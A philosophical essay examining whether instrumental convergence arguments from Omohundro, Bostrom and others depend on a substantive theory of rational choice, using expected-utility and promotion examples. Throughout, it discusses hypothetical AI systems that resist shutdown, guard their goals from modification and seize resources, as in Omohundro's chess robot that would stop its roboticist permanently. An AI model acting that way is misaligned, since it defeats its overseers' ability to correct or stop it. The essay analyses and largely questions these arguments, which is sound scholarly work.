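# Whether instrumental convergence arguments presuppose a substantive theory of rational agency

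## The argument that different AI agents will share intermediate goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate, or instrumental, goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. If one person saves money to travel and another saves money to open a shop, they share an instrumental goal but have different final goals. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to AI systems. A system that aims only to make paperclips and one that aims only to compute digits of pi have no final goal in common, but more computing power would help both of them, and being switched off would stop both from making progress.

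If the thesis is true, people can predict that such systems will tend to protect their own existence and gather resources, even without knowing their final goals. This may bring the systems into conflict with people who want to switch them off or who need the resources. However, nearly every version of the argument is about "rational" or "intelligent" agents, and philosophers disagree about how much we assume by using those words.

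### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper describes "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used "drive" to mean only a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that systems that seek goals will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improvement will lead them to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. It will also make them behave much like the rational agent in economics. They will then protect the utility function from modification, and the machinery that measures utility from corruption. They will also protect themselves from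 harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 presentation of the paper, explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody gave it a desire to survive or acquire wealth. But it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it rates that outcome very low and will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with chess as they do with nearly everything else, and it has no built-in concern for anyone who loses out as a result.

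Omohundro's argument involved a rational agent from the start. In the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal". That definition includes a way of choosing as well as a goal. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), is more explicit and derives the drives from a rational system that maximizes expected utility. He also had a separate argument for expecting AI systems to become rational in this sense, based on the losses that inconsistent preferences invite. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of his forecast, distinguishes the claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives from the claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim.

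### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the argument as a pair of theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns which agents are possible and leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

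Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like means-end rationality, which is skill in choosing suitable means to one's goals, whatever they are. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to accept. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be a superb planner, and the thesis requires only that a superb planner can have strange goals. The thesis also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that belief alone can never move anyone to act. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have desires strong enough to override them.

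Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the wider case for an AI catastrophe is invalid because it also relies on a different notion, general intelligence, when it predicts superintelligent machines. Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument against them. Their dispute is about the wider case, and the narrow notion is enough for instrumental convergence on its own, since it concerns agents that are good at finding means.

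Bostrom argues that we can partly predict how a superintelligent machine would behave, even if final goals can vary freely. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

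Bostrom gives five examples of shared intermediate goals. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so survival is useful even if the agent places no value on its own life. The agent is also more likely to work for its present goals later if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can copy itself or change bodies. Something must still pursue the goal, but it need not be the same machine. Cognitive enhancement improves an agent's decisions, and better technology lets it produce more of what it values from the same inputs. The fifth example is acquiring resources. A mature technology could turn matter and free energy to almost any use, and even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of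 the cosmos for extra computers and defences. Even an agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips would have no clear limit on its resource use. It could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't take away anything else it valued.

Most of Bostrom's qualifications to these examples concern the effort or resources an agent would have to spend. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. (The sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has found a suitable rock and attached itself permanently.) New technology takes effort to obtain and to learn. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't travel through space easily, or whose rivals have already taken the available resources. But the thesis as stated leaves out what an agent must spend to get the useful things. It goes straight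 from what an agent would gain by *having* them to what agents will probably do.

### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom's sentence therefore contains two claims. The usefulness claim is that things like power and resources would help achieve most final goals. The pursuit claim is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the two and rejects the inference from the first to the second. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the money is not worth the time it would take to get and the attempt might fail. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on the time and resources it would take, the risks, and what else the agent could be doing.

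Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even if there were no danger of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This reasoning has less force against the agents in the standard examples, which by hypothesis care only about paperclips or pi. Gallow's point applies even to them, since an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat that goal by stopping to hoard resources on the way to the shop.

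Saying that an agent "has an incentive" to get resources can mean either that they would be valuable to it once it had them or that it would be rational for it to go and get them, and the difference is easy to miss. Gallow complains that writers establish the first claim, which is easier to show, and then rely on the second. Some defenders of convergence accept part of this criticism. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes to Gallow that an argument that establishes the direction of an agent's motive but not its strength yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

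So the argument needs a further premise about the agent's decision rule, which is whatever takes it from its goals and beliefs to a choice. An agent may have a goal and correctly believe that resources would help with it, but the usefulness claim doesn't specify how the agent chooses. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a partial defence of convergence, Tarsney (2025) says that one can predict some of an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final goals, *if* one can predict that it will be at least minimally instrumentally rational. Tarsney's formal model treats minimal rationality as the maximization of expected utility. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", but notes that it concerns instrumental rationality and doesn't restrict how the agent ranks final outcomes. Thorstad also observes that arguments for the pursuit claim often treat artificial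 agents as optimizers of this kind, and that this may need defending.

### A plan that is useful and still not worth pursuing

Expected utility is a weighted average. To find the expected utility of an action, take each outcome the action might have, multiply its utility (how strongly the agent prefers it, as a number) by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

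An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the maximizer leaves it. An agent's choice under uncertainty therefore depends on how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on how it ranks them.

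Now suppose an agent has a single project, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that its expected utility is the probability of success. If the agent acts directly, it succeeds with probability 0.80. With extra resources, it would succeed with probability 0.95, but the attempt to gather them works only 80% of the time, and a failed attempt ends the project.

| Situation or plan | Probability of success |
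|---|---|
| Act directly | 0.80 |
| Act with the resources already in hand | 0.95 |
| Try to gather the resources, then act | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |

The resources are useful, since having them would raise the agent's chance of success by 15 percentage points, but seeking them lowers it by 4 points. An expected utility maximizer would leave them alone because it is rational. The usefulness claim is therefore true of this agent even though the pursuit claim is false.

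A small change in these numbers can make gathering resources first the better plan. This happens once the attempt to gather them succeeds more than about 84% of the time (0.80 ÷ 0.95), and if it succeeds 95% of the time, the longer plan succeeds with probability 0.90. This is relevant to a reply that Gallow reports hearing in conversation, that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at much lower cost than people can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis forbids. That seems right for some costs, since a machine devoted to calculating pi may not want to spend a second on anything else. It is less convincing for the cost in the example, which is only the risk that the project fails, because more skill would reduce that risk whatever the project was. Anyone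 making the reply must still show that the risk falls far enough, which depends on the agent's situation. Tarsney reaches a matching result in the general case, that an expected utility maximizer will accept a small enough danger of a bad outcome in exchange for a sufficiently broad gain in what it can bring about.

The choice also depends on the decision rule, even among agents with the same goal and the same beliefs about the odds. With the original numbers, an agent that accepted any plan with at least a 75% chance of success could choose either option. One that always moved towards the strongest position it might reach, and ignored the chance of never reaching it, would gather resources and serve its own goal less well.

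### A theory, a definition or a forecast

What kind of claim is the premise that advanced AI agents will choose rationally? Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, while economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory's predictions about people fail in many real situations, but that these failures don't settle whether people ought to follow it.

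The premise might be a substantive theory of rational choice, in which case the argument inherits the disputes about that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in a companion entry on the rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility theory as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" and then surveys alternatives that allow, for example, for aversion to risk or for goods that are hard to compare.

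"Rational" might instead be just a label for agents that choose effective means to their goals, as Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system and Bostrom's use of "intelligence" both suggest. A definition can't be refuted, but someone would still have to show that the AI systems people are worried about satisfy it.

Finally, the premise may be a forecast about the systems people will actually build, in which case the disagreement is partly empirical. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records Eric Drexler's early argument that AI development could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that plans towards a goal, along with the worry that people would have strong incentives to build such agents anyway. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the picture of an intelligent agent as a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal,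 arguing that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and that truly intelligent machines would need similar flexibility. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis and looks for signs of it in a language model's responses, a method better suited to testing a forecast than to checking a definition.

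## "Rational" as a definition and "rational" as a theory

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rational" because some philosophers use the latter in a richer sense that also covers what an agent wants. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

If "rational" means no more than this, its use in the argument is a matter of convention, and instrumental convergence doesn't need a theory of rational agency. There are good reasons to read it this way. Bostrom chose the narrow notion because he wanted to work out what different kinds of system would do. Suppose a machine plans a bank fraud without a single mistake. Even if a philosopher showed that the fraud was imprudent, immoral, or contrary to reason in some deeper sense, the bank would still have lost the same amount of money. Bostrom makes the general point that a system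 can fail such standards and still be very powerful.

Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently is just as undemanding. It doesn't depend on Hume's view of motivation, and it even allows for a machine with nothing that corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, as long as someone could build it to pursue any given goal. Bostrom suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for such cases.

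### What the definition leaves out

We can test whether a word is only a label by replacing it with its definition and checking whether the argument still works. If we replace Bostrom's "intelligent agent" with "skilled planner", the usefulness claim still holds, since it concerns what would help with a goal and not how an agent chooses. It is less clear whether the pursuit claim does. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its true instrumental reasons, and so to act in ways that serve its goals.

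The definition does explain why the agent would recognize its reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what fits with an agent's attitudes from what the agent really has reason to do. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently when she mixes the petrol with tonic, but on one view she has no reason to do it. An agent that predicts well will make fewer mistakes like hers, so what it believes to be useful will more often be useful.

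Being able to find good means is different from being disposed to take them. A man may know that he has to get up now to catch his train, and still stay in bed. Read literally, Bostrom's definition describes a skill, and he mentions that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. We have to add that the agent uses its skill when it chooses what to do. This is a mild addition that Bostrom could put into the definition.

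It is harder to say what makes one plan better than another. When an agent has a single project that either succeeds or fails, the better plan is presumably the one with the higher chance of success. But outcomes often come in degrees, and some plans combine a large gain with a small risk of ruin. A definition in terms of skill doesn't settle how to compare these plans. In his footnote about the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, Bostrom compares them with a particular rule, expected utility maximization. An agent that stopped when it was 99.9% sure of its 32 paperclips might predict and plan just as well. So the conclusion about endless resource use comes from the rule, not from skill alone.

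### Three meanings of "substantive"

Whether the argument presupposes a "substantive" theory depends on what "substantive" means. People use the word for assumptions about at least three matters, and Bostrom takes a different position on each.

| Subject of the assumption | Example | Bostrom's position |
|---|---|---|
| What agents should want | It is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays | He takes no side |
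| How goals determine choices | A rational agent maximizes expected utility | His definition includes no such rule, but the paperclip example uses one |
| What real systems are like | Advanced AI systems will plan towards goals in the wider world | The orthogonality thesis doesn't require this, but a forecast about actual machines does |

Bostrom expressly disclaims only the view about what to want. He is also cautious about what real systems are like, since the orthogonality thesis covers only possible agents. But he isn't similarly cautious about how agents choose. Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends, but not about the means it would use to achieve them.

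Because the word has these different uses, writers can appear to disagree when they are discussing different things. Thorstad thinks the argument needs more substantive assumptions about the nature and motivations of artificial agents than many authors have supposed. The missing assumptions concern how developers design the systems, how well the systems can learn, and what environments they train in. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usefulness of self-preservation can't show that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult unless we add substantial further assumptions. Someone could accept both criticisms without objecting to expected utility theory.

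Tarsney, by contrast, uses "rational" for an assumption about the decision rule. The model represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice in the tree. Tarsney assumes that, in every tree, the agent follows a strategy that maximizes the expected value of the same utility function.

Requiring the same function to work in every tree is demanding, because the agent must rank the situations it could move into in one fixed order, regardless of what else is on offer or what it did earlier. A diner might pick the middle-priced of three wines because it is neither the cheapest nor the most expensive, but switch to the cheapest if the restaurant ran out of the most expensive. Her ranking of the two remaining wines depends on whether the third is available, yet she isn't obviously bad at getting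 what she wants.

So Tarsney is right to call the assumption substantive, even though it does not specify an agent's final goals, so a paperclip maximizer and a philanthropist can both satisfy it.

Tarsney also notes that this is the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in work on machine learning and AI safety. That is a good reason to adopt it in a paper that assesses this literature, but a weaker reason to believe that AI systems will satisfy it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes agents in the same way and gives two reasons to expect them to behave like this. One is a family of theorems that derive utility maximization from axioms about preferences, though Tarsney doubts that arguments of this sort justify the assumption. The other is that developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores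 what the agent does.

### A chess robot on both readings

Omohundro's chess robot is a good test because his 2013 version is explicitly a "rational chess robot" whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. He says the robot will want money for chess books and tutors, and that if it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently.

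Suppose we stipulate that the robot is "rational" if it considers every action open to it, on the board and off it, and takes the one with the highest expected number of wins. The conclusion is then a conditional: if the robot is rational in this sense, knows that unplugging it would end its chess, and can prevent this without hurting its chess, it will prevent it. Hardly anyone would deny that. A critic can also accept the definition and argue about what else follows from it, as Gallow does by using decision theory to test the convergence thesis. But we can't use the conditional to predict what a particular machine will do until somebody shows that the machine meets the definition.

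An ordinary chess program does not meet the definition of "rational" as choosing well among all possible actions. The program looks ahead through sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. It plays chess better than any human, but it has no representation of the room, the roboticist or its own power supply, and keeping the roboticist away from the plug isn't one of the moves it compares. Anyone can switch it off, even when it is about to win. Its skill at chess therefore doesn't imply that it will resist being switched off. To argue that it is rational because it plays superb chess, and will resist because it is rational, would be to use "rational" first for skill at chess and then for choosing well among all possible actions. Current AI agents represent much more of the world than a chess program does, and how far they meet the definition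 is a serious question.

Omohundro saw that he had to connect the definition to actual machines. In his 2008 talk, he argued that systems able to improve themselves would remove their own irrationalities, before inviting the audience to "proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". He later described rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. This is more than a convention because it is a forecast supported by an argument. But the argument starts with a system that already judges actions, including rewriting its own code, by how they affect its goal in the wider world, and the chess program does not do this.

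If we don't stipulate a meaning for "rational" but use it in the sense that philosophers argue about, we have to know which rule rationality imposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fairly modest one. An agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it intends a certain means, and doesn't intend the means. Say the robot intends to win a game on Saturday, and believes it will do so only if it intends to stop the roboticist from unplugging it on Friday. It is incoherent unless it forms that second intention or gives up on Saturday's game. As long as it keeps the aim of winning, the rule favours self-protection.

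The modest rule gives much less support to the claim that the robot must seek money and tutors. The robot may well win without tutors, so they aren't a necessary means. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can refuse to fly without being incoherent, because she may be planning to go by sea. Most of the things on Bostrom's list would likewise help but are seldom the only way to reach a goal. To show that the robot must seek tutors, we need a stronger rule, such as one requiring it to do whatever gives the highest expected number of wins. That is expected utility maximization again, and anyone who relies on it here has to defend it as a requirement of reason.

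Even the modest rule is controversial. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers largely agree that an incoherent agent violates *some* requirement, but they disagree about which requirement it is and whether we ought to comply with it.

Winning this dispute wouldn't complete the argument either. Even if philosophers proved that every agent ought to maximize expected utility, it wouldn't follow that the chess robot does so, any more than it follows that people do. A theory of how agents *ought* to choose is therefore not enough to predict how machines will behave. It also isn't necessary, because evidence that the machines roughly maximize expected utility would be enough without it. I think this is the strongest point in favour of the conventional reading, but it makes the prediction depend on how well real systems match the definition.

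### Idealized agents and real machines

No machine will match it perfectly, since finding the very best action in a complicated world would take an impossible amount of computation. A defender of the conventional reading can reply that the match doesn't have to be perfect, because scientists predict a great deal with models that are false in detail. The economist Robin Hanson defended this practice in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson treated the agents in his analyses as black boxes and assumed they were similar to humans. Hanson answered that every tractable model leaves out nearly everything. Physicists usually treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless, and economists usually assume that people live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes, until they have a reason to be more realistic.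 Hanson thinks we should ask which false assumptions would mislead us most.

Tarsney makes a similar point about the idealized notions of power in the model. Results about infinitely repeated games are informative even though nobody plays one, and a defender could say the same about agents that always maximize.

Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, suggest that AIs may respect the idealized assumptions of rationality better than people do. They describe AI researchers as trying to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes called rationality "a shared construct between AI and economics". The researchers' aim is some evidence about what they will produce, but Parkes and Wellman make their proposals conditional on AI achieving it, or at least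 coming close enough for the idealization to be useful.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) offers a way to make "close enough" more precise. It considers an AI that maximizes expected utility only approximately and can tell two options apart only if their expected utilities differ by more than a margin λ. To rule out an option, observers need another one to beat it by more than λ on every internal model of the world that the AI might have.

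We can apply this to the agent from the previous section, which has a single project and an 80% chance of success if it acts directly. Let λ be 0.05, and suppose that the agent could prevent a shutdown without giving anything up and with no risk of failure.

| Choice | Expected utilities | Difference | Can observers rule out the worse option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent or allow a permanent shutdown | 0.80 against 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
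| Gather resources first or act directly, if gathering works 95% of the time | 0.90 against 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Act directly or gather resources first, if gathering works 80% of the time | 0.80 against 0.76 | 0.04 | No |

The idealization works well for the shutdown, because even a clumsy maximizer would notice a difference of 0.80. It fails in the last case, where an exact maximizer would act directly but an approximate one might do either. So predictions about survival can hold for much less exact maximizers than predictions about modest gains in resources can. However, the shutdown result also depends on what the agent believes. If observers think the agent might expect its owner to switch it on again in time to finish the project, they can't rule out that it will allow the shutdown, because the difference is zero given that belief.

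A model can also be accurate in one setting and useless in another. In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman compared economic models to a model of expert billiard players in which the players make rapid calculations from the formulas of physics (passage reproduced on the economics website Evonomics). Nobody thinks the players really do this, but they wouldn't be experts unless they could reach essentially the same result. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, observes that methodologists have had "few kind words" for Friedman's essay, though it is still influential.

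Friedman's reasoning is persuasive for billiards because we want to predict the players' shots, and they have already proved that they are good at making them. It gives us no basis for predicting whether they are honest. Similarly, a chess program's success justifies assuming that it will choose moves as if it were maximizing its chance of winning, but not assuming anything about how it would respond to someone trying to unplug it.

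The reply therefore needs some reason to think that the same pattern of choice extends to the situations the convergence thesis is about. Training might provide one, if systems earned more reward by coping with interruptions and shortages as well as by doing their ordinary work. So might an examination of a system's internal workings, if they showed that it plans for its own future the way it plans everything else. Using a numerical reward in training isn't enough. *Math for AI safety* treats a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training as an important advance yet to be made. A defender of convergence can do without such a theory, since the thesis is meant to yield predictions without knowledge of the final goal. But some single utility function must at least roughly fit the system's choices, both in its daily work and when its survival or resources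 are at stake.

How reliable the model must be depends on its use. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. By that standard, a model could be wrong about half of all such agents and still justify precautions. But that model would only weakly support Bostrom's stronger statement that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

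## What it takes for an action to promote a goal

Whether something improves an agent's chances depends on the alternative. A car improves a commuter's chances of getting to work on time if she would otherwise walk, but perhaps not if she would otherwise take the train. Bostrom argues that resources increase an agent's chances of achieving most final goals, but he doesn't name the alternative. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Sharadin argues that this omission undermines the case for convergence. On Sharadin's view, Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of promotion, the relation an action has to a goal it helps bring about. Philosophers have developed two main kinds of account, and Sharadin argues that neither supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

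### From goals to resources in three steps

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever those goals are.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

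The conclusion follows from the premises, and Sharadin accepts the first premise, as most philosophers do. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up her umbrella. She has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes, or if she would rather get wet.

The second premise also looks plausible. An agent can use energy for almost anything, and it can trade any energy it doesn't need for something it does need. But Sharadin thinks intuition is a poor guide here, because people who accept the conclusion might reasonably decide that nobody should build such machines, and they should know what "promotes" means before they decide that.

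Even if the argument is sound, it establishes less than the pursuit claim, because agents often have reasons they don't act on. Under the first premise, an agent has a reason to do anything that promotes one of its goals, even if doing it ruins all the others. Sharadin sets aside how strong these reasons are, but suspects they are extremely weak. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a similar difficulty about survival. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, so we can't predict what the agent will do until we know what else it wants and how much.

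### Higher than what?

On the probability account, an action promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely than some baseline:

P(goal, given the action) > baseline

In *Reason to Promotion Inferences* (2015), DiPaolo and Behrends call the choice of baseline the "Baseline Question". Sharadin considers three answers and gives a counterexample to each.

Mark Schroeder's baseline is the probability that the agent will achieve the goal by doing nothing. This works for the umbrella. But suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, where the department has already decided to hire him unless he does something gauche, like asking about his application. If he does anything at all, he will lose the job. Doing nothing is then his only way to get it, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal, because the probability of getting the job by doing nothing is the baseline and so can't exceed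 it.

Stephen Finlay's baseline is the probability of the goal if the agent doesn't perform the action. Suppose Artie will get the job if he emails the chair of the department or the dean, but not if he emails the president. If he doesn't email the chair, he will email the dean. His chance of getting the job is 1 whether or not he emails the chair, so by this baseline emailing the chair doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success. Eden Lin denies that cases like this are counterexamples, arguing that nothing an agent does can promote a goal that is certain to be achieved anyway.

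Lin's own baseline is the probability of the goal just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests it on Artie's later attempt to get tenure. Artie is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly, but he might publish only now and then, or not at all.

| Publication plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic | 0.10 | 0.75 |
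| None | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before he chooses, his overall chance of tenure is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If Artie starts to publish regularly, his chance of achieving his goal rises to 0.95. If he starts to publish sporadically, it falls to 0.75, so on Lin's account sporadic publication works against his goal. Sharadin finds this absurd, because a plan with a 75% chance of success gives Artie at least some reason to adopt it. The baseline is above 0.75 only because he was likely to do something even better.

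Sharadin adapted this case from one about a marathon runner in an earlier paper. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, report that Lin knew his account had such results and was willing to accept them. Lin's view has some plausibility, since Artie's colleagues might well say he was hurting his chances by publishing so little. But they would be comparing his output with what they had expected from him. If he had been about to give up publishing altogether, they would have urged him to write at least the occasional paper.

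The choice of baseline also affects what we can conclude about AI. Imagine a machine with a modest goal that it is certain to achieve with either moderate or extreme resources, and certain not to achieve with none. Gathering extreme resources promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with what the machine would otherwise have done, if it would have gathered moderate resources. And if the machine was already certain to gather extreme resources, its chance of success was already 1, so on Lin's account gathering them doesn't promote the goal either. This last result is awkward for anyone who hopes to predict behaviour from reasons, because it means a machine that is certain to take the resources has no instrumental reason to take them.

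### One act rather than another

Sharadin's remedy, which comes from the paper with Dellsén, is to stop looking for a single baseline. An act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act:

Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if and only if P(goal, given A) > P(goal, given B)

This handles all of Artie's problems. Doing nothing rather than anything else promotes his getting the job. Writing to the chair rather than the president promotes it too, but writing to the chair rather than the dean doesn't, since both are certain to work. Publishing sporadically promotes his getting tenure if the alternative is not publishing (a 0.75 chance against 0.001), but not if the alternative is publishing regularly (0.75 against 0.95). When people say that something promotes a goal without naming an alternative, the conversation usually makes clear what they are comparing it with.

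If promotion is contrastive in this way, so are the instrumental reasons that depend on it. In Sharadin's example, cooking and eating people rather than poison will promote almost anything Brett wants, since poison would kill him. Brett therefore has an instrumental reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but it would be very misleading to conclude that he has an instrumental reason to eat people. His reason is a concern for others only if he is likely to face a choice between the two.

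Sharadin mentions that Luke Elson has defended a probability account that also avoids the counterexamples, but without using contrasts. Elson's account seems no more helpful to Bostrom than the contrastive one, because gathering extreme resources will seldom outrank every other act available to a superintelligent agent.

### Extreme resources, moderate resources or none

The second premise of Bostrom's argument now needs an alternative to extreme resources, and Sharadin considers two.

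| Alternative | Do extreme resources rather than this promote almost any goal? | Would a reason to prefer them to this be alarming? |
|---|---|---|
| No resources | Very plausibly | Only if the agent had no other choice |
| Moderate resources | No | Yes |

Almost any agent will do better with extreme resources than with none. But this reason to prefer extreme resources is dangerous only when those are the only two options, and there is no reason to expect that they usually will be. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent such situations by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. The suggestion is meant as a point about the argument, which was supposed to establish danger in a wide range of situations and so shouldn't depend on whether artificial agents receive an income.

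A reason to prefer extreme resources to *moderate* ones would be much more worrying, assuming people can live safely alongside an agent with moderate resources but not one with extreme resources. But many goals provide no such reason. Sharadin's example is the goal of buying a stick of gum right now at the corner store, for which a dollar is as good as a million. Some goals, such as belonging to the middle class, even count against having extreme resources.

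This explains why similar arguments in moral and political philosophy can seem much safer. Sharadin compares Bostrom's argument with John Rawls's account of primary goods, which are things people want whatever their idea of a good life. Rawls uses the account to argue for principles of justice that would secure everybody an acceptable share of these goods. His argument requires only that people with very different aims would all prefer a decent share to none. Bostrom's argument requires almost all agents to want an extreme amount, which doesn't follow from resources being useful for almost everything.

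Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of promotion. Thorstad argues that even if many intelligent agents will pursue power, the case for catastrophe requires them to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but hardly anyone seeks control of the world. So a reader who rejects the contrastive account still has to explain why machines would seek that much power.

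### Fit between a goal and the world

On the other kind of account, the fit account, an act promotes a goal when the world in which the agent performs it fits the goal more closely than the world did before. Suppose an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world in which it has counted 99% of them fits its goal more closely than a world in which it has counted half.

This account is appealing partly because it allows people to promote goals they can't achieve. DiPaolo and Behrends discuss Agatha, who wants to live forever and can take a pill that will extend her life by a thousand years. If her chance of living forever is zero with or without the pill, the probability account gives her no reason to take it. A defender of fit can say that a world where she lives longer is closer to what she wants. DiPaolo and Behrends reply that she probably also wants to live another thousand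 years, and that this second desire explains her reason just as well. If she really only wants to live forever, they don't find it obvious that she has a reason to take the pill.

Sharadin argues that the fit account doesn't help Bostrom. If someone with a million dollars gains one more, the world is no closer to one in which she has bought her gum. A world in which the sand-counter owns a continent doesn't match its goal any better than one in which it owns a bucket, unless more sand has been counted there. Extreme resources automatically fit only goals that already include having them, but Bostrom's argument was meant to cover almost any goal. The reply that resources would make a complete count more likely relies on the probability account, not the fit account.

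This part of Sharadin's case is less persuasive, because the simple fit account has trouble with preparations of every kind. Sharadin and Dellsén themselves point out that if you want $100 and spend your only dollar on a lottery ticket, you will most likely end up further from $100 than you were. Buying the ticket therefore works against your goal if judged by fit alone, even though it is your only chance of achieving it. If a lottery ticket doesn't qualify as a means to winning on this account, it is unsurprising that resources don't qualify as a means to counting sand. The account's failure to support convergence is therefore little evidence against it.

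It also doesn't help to say that an act promotes a goal if it either raises the goal's probability or improves the fit, as Sharadin once proposed. Sharadin and Dellsén imagine Annie, who wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. She can swap all of them for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. The swap raises her chance of having 100 bars from zero to 1%, so it would count as promoting her goal, although it is plainly a bad deal.

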